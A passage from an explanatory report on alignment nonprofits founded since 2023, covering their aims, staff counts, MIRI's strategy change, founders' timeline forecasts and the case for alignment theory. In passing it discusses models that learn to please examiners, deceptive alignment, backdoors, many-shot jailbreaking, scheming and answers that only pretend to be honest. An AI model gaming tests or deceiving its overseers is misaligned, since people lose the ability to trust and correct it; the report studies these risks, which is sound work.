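# Independent alignment nonprofits founded since 2023 that pursued foundational technical research

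## Which organisations are meant, and what counts as foundational

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Between 2023 and 2026, much of the independent work in the field went into testing particular models and influencing policy. A few new nonprofits took a more theoretical approach, trying to explain how AI systems learn, represent the world and choose actions. The main ones are Timaeus, Simplex, Transluce and LawZero. This report also counts several small groups in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents, goals and reasoning, and Resolution, a larger nonprofit that the people behind Timaeus helped to start in 2026.

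### What it means to align a system

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace an unwanted result to the line that caused it. Developers of large AI models instead choose a neural network design and a large body of data, then run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data well, so nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who co-founded Simplex, told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that such models are more like something grown than something engineered, because people set the conditions and start the process but do not control what comes out.

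According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work, trained systems can behave as though they had goals, but it is hard to find out or control what they are "trying" to do. A powerful system that was trying to manipulate people could do serious harm, so ARC wants to find ways to train models to be helpful and honest. ARC also expects today's methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them far enough. No experiment has settled this forecast, which comes from a group that exists to work on the problem.

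Suppose two chatbots give identical, perfect answers throughout a safety test, but one has learned to be honest and the other has learned what examiners reward. The difference may show only later, when someone gives them a long task with real consequences. Resolution's founders say they want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they cannot easily control.

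### Foundational research, evaluations and policy work

Foundational technical research aims to explain how AI systems learn, represent and decide. An early result from Simplex is an example. Shai and his co-founder Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, trained a transformer (the type of network behind ChatGPT) to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a simple random process. They used an existing theory of what a good predictor must keep track of to work out the shape that the network's internal activity should form, and then found that shape in the network. It was a fractal resembling a Sierpinski triangle, a triangle with ever smaller triangles cut out of it, in which each point stands for one set of beliefs about what may come next. The use of toy data limits what the result can show about commercial chatbots, but the work counts as foundational because it tested a general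 claim about what training on prediction puts inside a network.

An evaluation is a test of what a particular AI model can do or tends to do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that specialises in them. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and set AI agents the same tasks. They then estimated, for each model, how long a task could be, in human working time, before the agent failed half the time. A government can learn a good deal from these figures about how fast AI is advancing, but very little about why a given model succeeds or fails.

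People who do policy work try to change what governments and companies do about AI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, January 2026) describes a typical case. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading AI laboratories. If AVERI succeeds, the result will be a rule or an industry practice.

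Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, cuts across these categories. Shai told Mahalingam that much of it is highly empirical, and that researchers often wonder whether a finding holds in situations they did not test. Examining one model's internals to learn why it gave one bad answer is close to an evaluation. Theoretical research may also lead to evaluations. In *Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) included in their plans "understanding-based evals", tests that they hoped to derive from their theory. Aim therefore separates the categories better than technique does, though one organisation can have two aims at once.

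### Four tests

An organisation belongs on the list if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is independent. No AI company and no government owns or runs it, although it may take grants or contracts from a government.
- It is a nonprofit, or it works inside a nonprofit that holds its money or employs its staff.
- It started in 2023 or later.
- Its aim at the start was foundational in the sense given above.

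Founders have explained what they expect to gain from independence and their choice of legal form. LawZero (2025) chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they may find only obstacles to alignment, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. In the same post, they acknowledge that a company would have given them model access, security and a view of its training runs.

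This report covers organisations founded in 2023 or later. Starting after 2023 would exclude Timaeus, the earliest of the main groups, which its founders announced on 22 October 2023 after planning it since June. An organisation's founding statement determines whether its aim qualifies. A later change of direction is part of its history and doesn't remove it from the list.

### The organisations

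Timaeus, founded in 2023, works on singular learning theory (SLT) and developmental interpretability. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of learning in models where many parameter settings behave alike. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a network during training. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, directed the research from the start. Van Wingerden and colleagues explained that Timaeus began under Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor (an established body that receives and administers money for a project). Timaeus has the label "non-profit" on its page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

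Riechers and Shai founded Simplex in 2024. They want a rigorous theory of the hidden internal structure of neural networks and how it relates to behaviour, and they hope it will also cover biological brains. They see understanding intelligence as a form of safety work, because they think nobody can reliably monitor or control a system without knowing how it works.

Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that launched in October 2024, according to SCAI's speaker biography *Jacob Steinhardt*. Steinhardt, who runs a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, founded it with Sarah Schwettmann. In their founding letter, they proposed training AI agents to study other AI systems and explain them to people, and releasing the tools openly, arguing that companies should not be the main judges of their own products' safety.

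LawZero announced its launch on 3 June 2025. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio is its president and scientific director, and it was incubated at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. LawZero's central idea is Scientist AI, a system that learns to understand the world and answers questions about it truthfully, without acting in it. Bengio's team suggests that such a system could monitor other AI systems that do act.

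The agent foundations groups are smaller and harder to define. Orthogonal is a European nonprofit whose founders wanted a formal solution to alignment that would still hold for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Another group formed around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. ALTER Israel (2025), which also works on AI oversight and biosecurity, reported mid-year that its work with Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, and its end-of-year update referred readers to CORAL for news of her research. A third group is a team inside Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen explains that he and four colleagues mean to continue in the spirit of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation, and to create "new theory for understanding minds".

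Resolution brought together Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who thought that a larger organisation could run many lines of research side by side. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch on 15 June 2026 under the name Sequent. The founders changed the name two weeks after launching because a month-old company that checks software by formal proof was already using it (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of AISI, is to lead the research, with directors under him who have wide freedom in their own areas. The founders are looking for what they call a priori confidence, meaning reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe.

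### Cases near the line

Goodfire is the easiest to exclude because it is a company, though some of its interpretability research is on questions close to those of Timaeus and Simplex.

ARC is excluded only because of its founding date. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced it as a new nonprofit on 27 April 2021. Its aims fit the list better than those of some organisations included. Its researchers look for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, and are currently trying to use such reasoning to learn more about a network's outputs than they could by random sampling. They give up on a method as soon as they can see a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, which lets them discard most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that this rule may cause it to miss methods that exploit the structure of real models. The date condition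 is still useful because Christiano chose foundational research before ChatGPT, whereas the founders of the listed groups chose it afterwards, when the rest of the field was turning towards tests and policy.

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within ARC that was becoming a separate nonprofit in late 2023. It does well on independence. Donations fund it, it has taken no money from AI companies, and only a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, AI companies give it free use of their models, and AISI is among its donors. METR is excluded because its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced systems can do, what risks they carry and how well safeguards work. It has recently begun to study whether agents might take actions that no human intended, but this work also concerns how particular systems behave.

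Apollo Research, which also appeared in 2023, no longer qualifies as either foundational or nonprofit. Evaluations of frontier models have been central to its work, and according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) it also has a governance team that turns technical concerns into policy proposals. Until 2026 it worked under a fiscal sponsor, as Timaeus did at its start. On 20 January of that year Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business that takes investors' money but is legally committed to a public purpose. Its leaders argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for their evaluations, and said they had discussed the possibility openly since 2023. Having a fiscal sponsor is therefore weak evidence that a group will stay a nonprofit.

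It is unclear whether Simplex is a separate organisation. In August 2025 Mahalingam, writing for the Astera Institute, a private foundation with an endowment in the billions of dollars, described Simplex as an Astera grantee. By mid-2026 the tie was closer. According to the advertisement for Simplex's *Research Scientist* post, the successful candidate would be employed by Astera, and the Simplex team leads the safety work in Astera's Neuro-AI programme. Astera's *AI Safety* page lists Simplex as the foundation's largest effort of this kind. Astera is therefore the current host, and accounts that put the arrangement in the past are mistaken.

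Simplex still qualifies because Astera, its host, is neither an AI company nor a government. However, the Neuro-AI programme that includes Simplex also has an arm that draws on neuroscience to engineer artificial general intelligence, so the foundation funds both people trying to understand such systems and people trying to build them. Simplex also depends on a single host, whereas LawZero named several donors when it launched.

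LawZero and Transluce easily meet the first three conditions but meet the last less clearly. LawZero wants to build a particular kind of system, which is partly engineering, but it qualifies because the design rests on a general account of how understanding the world differs from acting in it. Transluce is a less clear case. In a 2024 letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann wrote of understanding models' internal representations, which fits, but they also wanted to set an industry standard for assessing models. The 2026 advertisement for Transluce's *AI Behavior Engineer* post describes the laboratory's business as "scalable AI evaluation and oversight". If that had been its founding statement, Transluce would be grouped with METR.

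AISI is not on the list because it is a government body, whose stated mission, according to its site, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is. The work Irving and his colleagues did there is credited to the government, so only their work at Resolution, from its launch onwards, counts here.

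## Staff counts: the growth of evaluations and policy work

The post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists every AI safety organisation its author could find and estimates their staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. The first version gave 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations and 489 FTEs at 45 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. A reader then noticed that Apart Research appeared twice. The corrected version gives 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. Both versions total about 1,100 FTEs, up from the 400 the same author estimated in 2022.

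### How the author counted

The author found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and compiles reports. They then checked each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what they called an intuitive guess.

Several readers thought the author's guesses were wrong. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. He added that many university researchers do safety work without using the label, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The author agreed that the figure covers only people at organisations that focus on AI safety, and asked readers for the names of missing groups. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25 FTEs, thought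 perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and the author conceded that the figure might be too high.

The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The author estimated from fitted curves that the number of technical organisations grows by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, but assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff in every year since it started. The data therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. The staff curve mostly reflects when organisations started, so it cannot show whether evaluation groups hired faster than foundational ones. For non-technical organisations, the author fitted a straight line and calculated growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year and so has no constant percentage rate. The data do show roughly how large each kind of organisation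 was in September 2025.

### Evaluators and foundational researchers

The author's table lists three active organisations under "Evals", with 100 FTEs in total. AISI has 50, METR 31 and Apollo Research 19. The foundational groups that started in 2023 or later are much smaller. Transluce has 15 FTEs, Timaeus 8, Simplex 2 and Orthogonal 1. Decode Research, an interpretability group founded in 2024, has 2. These groups have 28 FTEs in total, or 38 with the 10 at LawZero, which the author filed under miscellaneous technical research. The totals in this paragraph were calculated from the table.

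The comparison changes a good deal depending on whether Transluce belongs with the evaluators and whether to count AISI, which is not independent. The author's table lists Transluce as an interpretability group, but the way it now describes its business could place it with the evaluators.

| How the groups are sorted | Evaluations | Foundational, without LawZero | Foundational, with LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
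| Author's figures unchanged | 100 | 28 | 38 |
| Transluce moved to evaluations | 115 | 13 | 23 |
| AISI removed | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Both changes | 65 | 13 | 23 |

Evaluators outnumber foundational researchers in every row, by ratios ranging from about 9 to 1 to 1.3 to 1. At the lowest ratio the gap is 12 people, and errors in a few guesses could close it. Another strong reason to leave AISI out is that its 50 FTEs are not all evaluators, since it also had the alignment team that some of Resolution's founders came from. With AISI excluded and Transluce classified according to its founding letter, METR alone has more staff than Transluce, Timaeus, Simplex, Decode Research and Orthogonal combined.

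The readers' objections affect this comparison less than the totals. The comparison doesn't include university or Chinese groups, so counting them would not change the ratio. One reader, noting how far the author had raised earlier estimates, suggested that the true numbers might be 50% to 100% higher. If only the foundational groups were undercounted, and their true staff count were double, at 56, the three evaluation bodies combined would still have more staff, though METR and Apollo alone would not.

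The author's three largest categories of technical safety work are miscellaneous research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, so evaluations do not dominate the field as a whole. Interpretability groups have 122 FTEs, more than the evaluators, but 69 of these work at two companies, Anthropic (40) and Goodfire (29), and another 17 work in two university groups. Foundational research is therefore small only among independent nonprofits. Goodfire alone has about as many people as the five nonprofits that make up the 28.

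The tilt towards evaluations is clearer among new organisations. The author's table lists 30 technical groups founded in 2023 or later, which employ 243 FTEs. The three evaluation bodies employ 41% of those FTEs, and the foundational groups, including LawZero, employ 16%.

### Policy staff

The non-technical table lists 19 organisations that began in 2023 or later, excluding MIRI, which the author entered again in 2024. They have 190 FTEs, five times the 38 at the foundational groups. Government bodies account for 85 of these: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 in AISI's governance staff, and 10 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart. The other organisations have 105.

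Few people in policy spend their time campaigning. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs, 79, or about one in six, are at organisations the author labels as advocacy groups, and most of the rest do research or governance. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. He argues that policy work is more neglected than technical research because AI companies and philanthropists put much more money into the technical side, though he says he made no serious attempt to measure the difference. His argument is compatible with the small size of Timaeus and Simplex, because his "technical research" includes everything the companies do, most of which is neither independent nor foundational.

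### Hiring, and figures for 2026

Job advertisements give some evidence that demand for evaluators has kept rising. The operator of an AI safety job board reports a sharp increase in vacancies for model evaluation, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and "preparedness" (judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability). Much of this demand comes from AI companies and government institutes. He gives no counts and finds many posts hard to classify, so his report is evidence that vacancies increased but doesn't show by how much.

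Counts of papers give a different picture from counts of staff. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, 55 about tests for dangerous capabilities and 27 about agent foundations. Evaluators often publish reports on their own websites rather than at conferences, which may partly explain the low count for dangerous-capability tests. Most of the authors also work outside the dedicated safety organisations. For 2026, the classification linked only 150 of 954 papers to a listed safety organisation or funder. The numbers suggest that academic interest in interpretability is strong, and that agent foundations is a tiny field by both papers and staff.

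### MIRI's change of strategy

A headcount can't show why people left one kind of work for another. The reasons are best documented for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which explained its decisions in a series of posts in 2024. The new team at Resolution wants to continue the older organisation's agent foundations work.

MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved to a more engineering-heavy programme, which Nate Soares, one of its leaders, judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed".

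Early in 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out three objectives in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Policy came first, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communications would support the policy work. Research came third, and Bourgon expected it to have a lower priority than the other two.

His first reason was that MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They thought that the field had made too little progress and that most researchers were not working on the central difficulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. His second reason was that the public and politicians had proved more willing to listen than MIRI had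 assumed. An article that Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Bourgon took part in a forum on AI in the US Senate. He thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly repeated both reasons.

A halt to AI development helps only if somebody uses the time, and mathematical research on agents looks like a good use of it. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human cognition and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Anyone who does not share that view has much less reason to give up the research. In another footnote, a MIRI staff member who dissented from the overall choice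 argues that research is MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted more technical work that regulators could use, including theoretical frameworks that drew on agent foundations.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they grew increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. Senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's work in the announcement, so its stated objection was to the odds of success rather than the quality of the research.

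MIRI (2024) explained that its leaders had concluded that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Lack of money does not explain the decision. In its December 2024 update, MIRI projected spending of $5.6 million for the year and expected to end it with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. The retreat from research also began before ChatGPT was released. According to the same update, MIRI began to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. ChatGPT and the public reaction to it influenced that turn more than the decision to scale back research.

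In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated his team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took up more of it afterwards. He had not yet found funding.

The field growth analysis lists MIRI as an agent foundations group with 10 FTEs until 2024, then as an advocacy group with 5. The figure of 5 is probably too low, since it would imply that MIRI spent more than $1 million per person in 2024. The analysis has no row for the members of the agent foundations team, who became independent researchers.

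## Founders' statements about timelines and tractability

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they no longer expected such research to produce useful results in the time available. The founders of Timaeus, Simplex, Transluce and Resolution saw the same advances in AI and went into foundational research anyway. The disagreement is about timelines (how soon very capable AI will arrive) and tractability (how likely a line of research is to make useful progress with the time and money available). The four nonprofits' founders have written a great deal about tractability but were vaguer about timelines. In their founding documents and progress reports before 2026, they set dates for their own projects but none for the arrival of very capable AI.

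### The statements in order, 2023–2026

When van Wingerden and colleagues announced Timaeus in October 2023, they described the problem as large and urgent but did not say how much time they thought was left. They concluded that Timaeus should recruit established scientists from universities, because the field was short of senior researchers and its younger members would fill the gap only eventually. They were also planning a university course for late 2024, so they evidently expected to have at least a few years.

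They said success was "not guaranteed" and published the strongest criticism of their approach that they knew. Developmental interpretability relies on phase transitions, which are stages in training when a network reorganises itself. If most of the important structure forms in this way, researchers can study a limited number of changes instead of billions of parameters. In 2023 nobody knew how common the transitions were, or whether they would be a good target for alignment work. Two years later, Murfet gave a partial answer in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that small systems show clear transitions, but that nobody really expects hundreds of obvious steps in the training of a large model, so finding the structure there will take more sensitive tools.

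Simplex's founders also gave no dates. In a 2024 funding proposal, Simplex set out a two-year plan and asked for money to employ four researchers for a year. Shai and Riechers said that good, dedicated people would solve the next theoretical problems. They also listed ways the work might disappoint. Some important features of a network might come from its particular design, which their theory does not cover. The theory applies most naturally to perfect predictors, and real models are imperfect. Like any kind of interpretability, their approach would also have to scale to the largest models.

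In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), the host noted that their published experiments had used random processes with five or fewer hidden states, and asked how worried he should be about processes with hundreds. Shai told him to be "excited, not scared". He argued that the smallest process that could generate all the text on the internet would be far too large for any existing model to represent in full, so models must be compressing it somehow, though he and Riechers did not yet know how. Riechers added that the theory at least lets them predict where the simple picture should break down, so they know where to look.

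Transluce's founding letter of October 2024 gives no timeline either. Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that the work was already urgent because people were adopting AI faster than any technology in recent memory, and even experts could not reliably predict how a system would behave once deployed. They considered the problem tractable because AI agents can examine large systems that people are too slow to examine by hand, and the agents can do more as computing power grows.

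A few months later, Timaeus (2025) was much more confident than it had been at its launch. Its staff had applied their main measurement, the local learning coefficient (an estimate of how complex a trained network effectively is), to models with billions of parameters, and they wrote that this eliminated their "main concerns around tractability". The measurement requires repeatedly sampling slightly altered versions of a network. They had feared that large models would need too many samples to be practical, but a few hundred were often enough. But in the same report they said they had not yet established that the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that the resulting knowledge would make AI safer.

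The report also described a portfolio of work meant to be useful across a range of timelines for powerful AI. Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements in current frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Over two years or more, it wanted to use the theory to develop sounder alignment methods, such as better ways of choosing training data. Its staff expected AI tools to speed up their own theory and experiments significantly during 2025.

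In 2025 interviews, the founders of Timaeus and Simplex did not predict a date for the arrival of powerful AI. Hoogland told The Cognitive Revolution that Timaeus could find circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, in models with three million parameters, and would quite likely do so in models with seven billion by the end of the year. Murfet thought it would be hard to turn deep learning into a proper engineering discipline, "especially in a short period of time". Shai told Mahalingam in August that powerful AI was already here, because models were solving mathematical problems at close to expert level. Riechers said that AI safety "may or may not be solvable" and that he hoped to give people a scientific basis for finding out. He and Shai also hope their theory will help make AI systems safer.

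Hoogland was more specific in February 2026, when he spoke to Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*. He thought AI could realistically be doing all AI research within three years. His median was "maybe" five years, and he thought it could take a decade. He put the chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently stunts humanity at 10 to 90%, a range so wide that it mainly reflects ignorance. In June, Resolution's founders, including Hoogland, wrote that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then. They use "short timelines" to mean about two to three years.

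### Fundraising, sincerity and delivery

Most of these documents were also appeals for support. Timaeus said at its launch that it could use another $500,000. Transluce invited donations and job applications in its letter, and Resolution's founders said they wanted to raise $100–150 million at first and perhaps ten times as much later. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Resolution's funding in 2026 came to $160 million.

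Founders who need money have reason to say that the problem is urgent and that their research could solve it. People who think theory is hopeless do not start theory organisations, so founders' statements are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. They do show what the founders were prepared to defend in public. Murfet gave up a tenured post for these beliefs, and Riechers turned down a tenure-track one. These choices are better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, but they are not evidence that the beliefs are true.

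Background also influenced the choice of research. Hoogland told Hsu that singular learning theory drew him partly because his training in physics gave him an advantage there. Riechers wrote his doctorate on computational mechanics, the branch of physics that Simplex applies to neural networks. At first he told Gietelink Oldenziel, the Timaeus co-founder who had contacted him unexpectedly, that it would be no use for AI safety. Shai had been interested in the same theory for years as a neuroscientist. They each already knew a theory, became alarmed about AI, and then came to think that the theory might help, rather than surveying every option and picking theory because it suited a five-year deadline.

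The founders' forecasts for their own projects can be compared with what happened. In 2024 Hoogland asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to fund four projects, and in August 2026 reported how they had turned out (Hoogland, 2026).

| Proposed project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tests based on understanding how a model reaches its answers | Became a project with AISI that Timaeus did not publish; some of the ideas went into a paper on compressing models |
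| Detecting backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) | Timaeus built no detector; someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
| Deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well only to hide its real aims) and networks' bias towards simple solutions | Led to a position paper, and to work on correcting biases in the models that score answers during training |
| Many-shot jailbreaking (overcoming safeguards with a long prompt full of examples) | Timaeus did not do it, but studied related questions later |

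Hoogland received $80,680, about 12% of what he had asked for, and other grants covered the remaining costs. Money was clearly part of the reason, but the unpublished project is more revealing. It was meant to distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that could solve the problems. In early 2025 Timaeus expected to finish it by April, and Hoogland said that scaling up the measurement had removed the primary hurdle. Timaeus did not publish it, because other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas and it had lost much of its value. Solving the engineering problem did not ensure a result even over a few months, so forecasts that depend on several such steps deserve more scepticism.

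### The case for theory on a short deadline

Resolution's founders made the fullest argument for doing theory now. Hoogland and Murfet had already given parts of it in interviews. It has five premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. The empirical methods of the AI companies are unlikely to give a priori confidence that it will be safe.
3. Theory could give some of that confidence.
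4. AI systems can now do enough of the work to make theoretical research much faster.
5. Theory helps researchers to reject false progress, which makes automated research more reliable.

They conclude that it is worth starting a large organisation for alignment theory now, even though nobody knows which theory will work.

### How many years are needed

Resolution's founders state the forecast without arguing for it, though Hoogland argued for it when he spoke to Hsu. His strongest evidence was METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, which have risen steadily for years. He warned that such trends eventually end, and said that people around him had become slightly more cautious about timelines over the past year. He mostly defers to METR, prediction markets and the research group Epoch for forecasts, so his estimate adds little independent evidence to theirs.

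The argument requires only a substantial chance that superintelligence arrives early, but it is strongest if the arrival is neither very soon nor very late. If superintelligence is twenty years away, theorists can proceed at a normal pace and have less reason to spend heavily on automation. If it is a year away, an organisation that is still hiring will have little effect. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. On the founders' shortest timelines, it would reach full size at about the time its results were needed.

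### What testing can and cannot establish

A company that trains a model, tests it and corrects the faults learns how that model behaves in the situations it tested. Resolution's founders call such methods "essentially reactive". They say the methods work but do not show when they will fail. Hoogland told The Cognitive Revolution that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour after release.

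Murfet applied the same concern to sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can often name. He likes the method but knows of no mathematical theory that connects the features to how a model will generalise, or behave on inputs it was not trained on. If a company inspects a model and then trains it further, the inspection may no longer apply. When he raised this with Chris Olah of Anthropic, Olah replied that further training probably reuses existing features and circuits. Murfet agreed that Anthropic's comparisons of models before and after such training are consistent with this, but he doubted that checking case by case would give a high level of assurance.

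An accident during the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 supports both sides. Staff mistakenly left out a dataset meant to teach the model how to respond to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model it deploys), so the model tended to follow harmful prompts. Nobody had predicted the fault, but Anthropic found it by testing the model's behaviour and patched it.

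The premise is nearly true by definition, since a test run after training cannot give anyone confidence beforehand. Past models do provide some evidence about future ones, though. Hoogland told Hsu that empirically minded researchers reason that each generation seems safer than the last, so the next will probably be safe too. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast AI moves from its present abilities to far beyond human ones. If the change takes decades, developers can learn from each generation and correct their mistakes, but if it is sudden, the last model they tested may be a poor guide to the first one that could do irreversible harm. Hoogland thinks the empirical researchers underestimate sudden jumps, and the older theorists underestimate how much the details of deep learning matter.

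Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a similar view of the present. He thinks today's surprising failures are broadly fine because companies have learned to monitor and work on them. But he wants better alignment techniques before AI systems begin to build large parts of their successors, even though Anthropic relies on the methods that Resolution criticises.

### What theory could add

Resolution's founders hope for two kinds of theoretical result. With a better understanding of deep learning, scientists might be able to rule out some behaviours by looking only at the training data and procedure. Theorists might also prove asymptotic guarantees, meaning that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low when quantities such as training time and data are large enough.

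Hoogland explained to Hsu how Irving thinks such a guarantee could be useful in practice, with AI debate as the example:

1. Developers train two AI agents to argue for and against a claim under fixed rules.
2. Theorists prove that when neither agent could do better by changing its strategy, the debate produces an honest answer. Game theorists call this state an equilibrium.
3. Researchers use learning theory to estimate how close the real training came to the equilibrium, and whether the remaining gap looks like random noise or like an answer that only pretends to be honest.
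4. If the gap is noise, more training should shrink it, so a developer can turn extra computing power into extra confidence.

Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to produce them for neural networks. Its founders intend to prove theorems that make assumptions about the training process, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They expect this to give them some confidence even where the assumptions do not strictly hold. How much is a matter of judgement, because the theorems guarantee nothing in those cases.

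The learning theory needed for the third step is also unfinished. In 2025 Hoogland said that singular learning theory has a principled link to how a network handles new data of the kind it was trained on, but is only a starting point for data of a different kind. The danger that Resolution was founded to address arises when a system moves from controlled situations into unfamiliar ones, where the theory is weakest. In February 2026 he told Hsu that the theory was not yet ready to support strong claims about real systems, though he thought it was the best place to start.

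Other researchers have lowered their expectations of interpretability. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. By July 2025, when he spoke to the podcast host Wiblin, he saw the field as one useful tool among many, with a large chance of moderate success rather than a small chance of enormous success. Resolution's founders accept a low chance of success. They know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and say that all of their bets could fail.

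The founders' answer is to pursue many theories at once. If an organisation pursues five theories, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, as Resolution has published no odds. Independence is also a generous assumption, because every theory on the list could fail for the same reason, such as too little time or no access to the best models. Pursuing several theories does not protect against a shared failure, and if there were a 50% chance of one, the probability of at least one success would fall to about 20%.

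### Automating the research

The founders have to show that theory can move faster than it has so far. They acknowledge that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, has changed how companies train frontier models, and that doing so within two or three years would be immensely hard. They blame the problem partly on small organisations being unable to afford the engineering that automation requires, so the admission also supports their proposal.

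The founders give two reasons to think automation may now be possible. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so AI can run experiments. Frontier models have also begun to contribute to research mathematics, and the founders cite the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. Timaeus had expected significant benefits from automation during 2025, and its former leaders now date the main improvement in coding agents to the end of that year. The forecast was therefore about right in direction, but perhaps somewhat early.

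Proving a clearly stated conjecture is still some way from solving alignment. Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and they say that AI systems lack the best human researchers' judgement about what is worth proving or testing. They argue that if artificial general intelligence is possible, automated alignment research must be possible too, but it may come only after AI systems have become misaligned. They are "not confident" that automation will work in time, even if the models are not scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing their own aims).

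Models make mistakes, and some are very hard to catch when the work depends on a researcher's judgement rather than a clear test. Resolution's founders refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion of such concerns. The concern is serious because automation that produced many plausible errors would give people unwarranted confidence.

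Hoogland also thinks that if AI systems can run huge numbers of experiments in parallel, most of the alignment research ever done might take place in a short period just before superintelligence. The AI companies will own the best models and most of the computers, so whether theory matters may depend on whether researchers can persuade them to use enough of that capacity on it. He told Hsu that he is more confident that the theory is right than that it will reach the companies in time.

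### Theory as a filter for false progress

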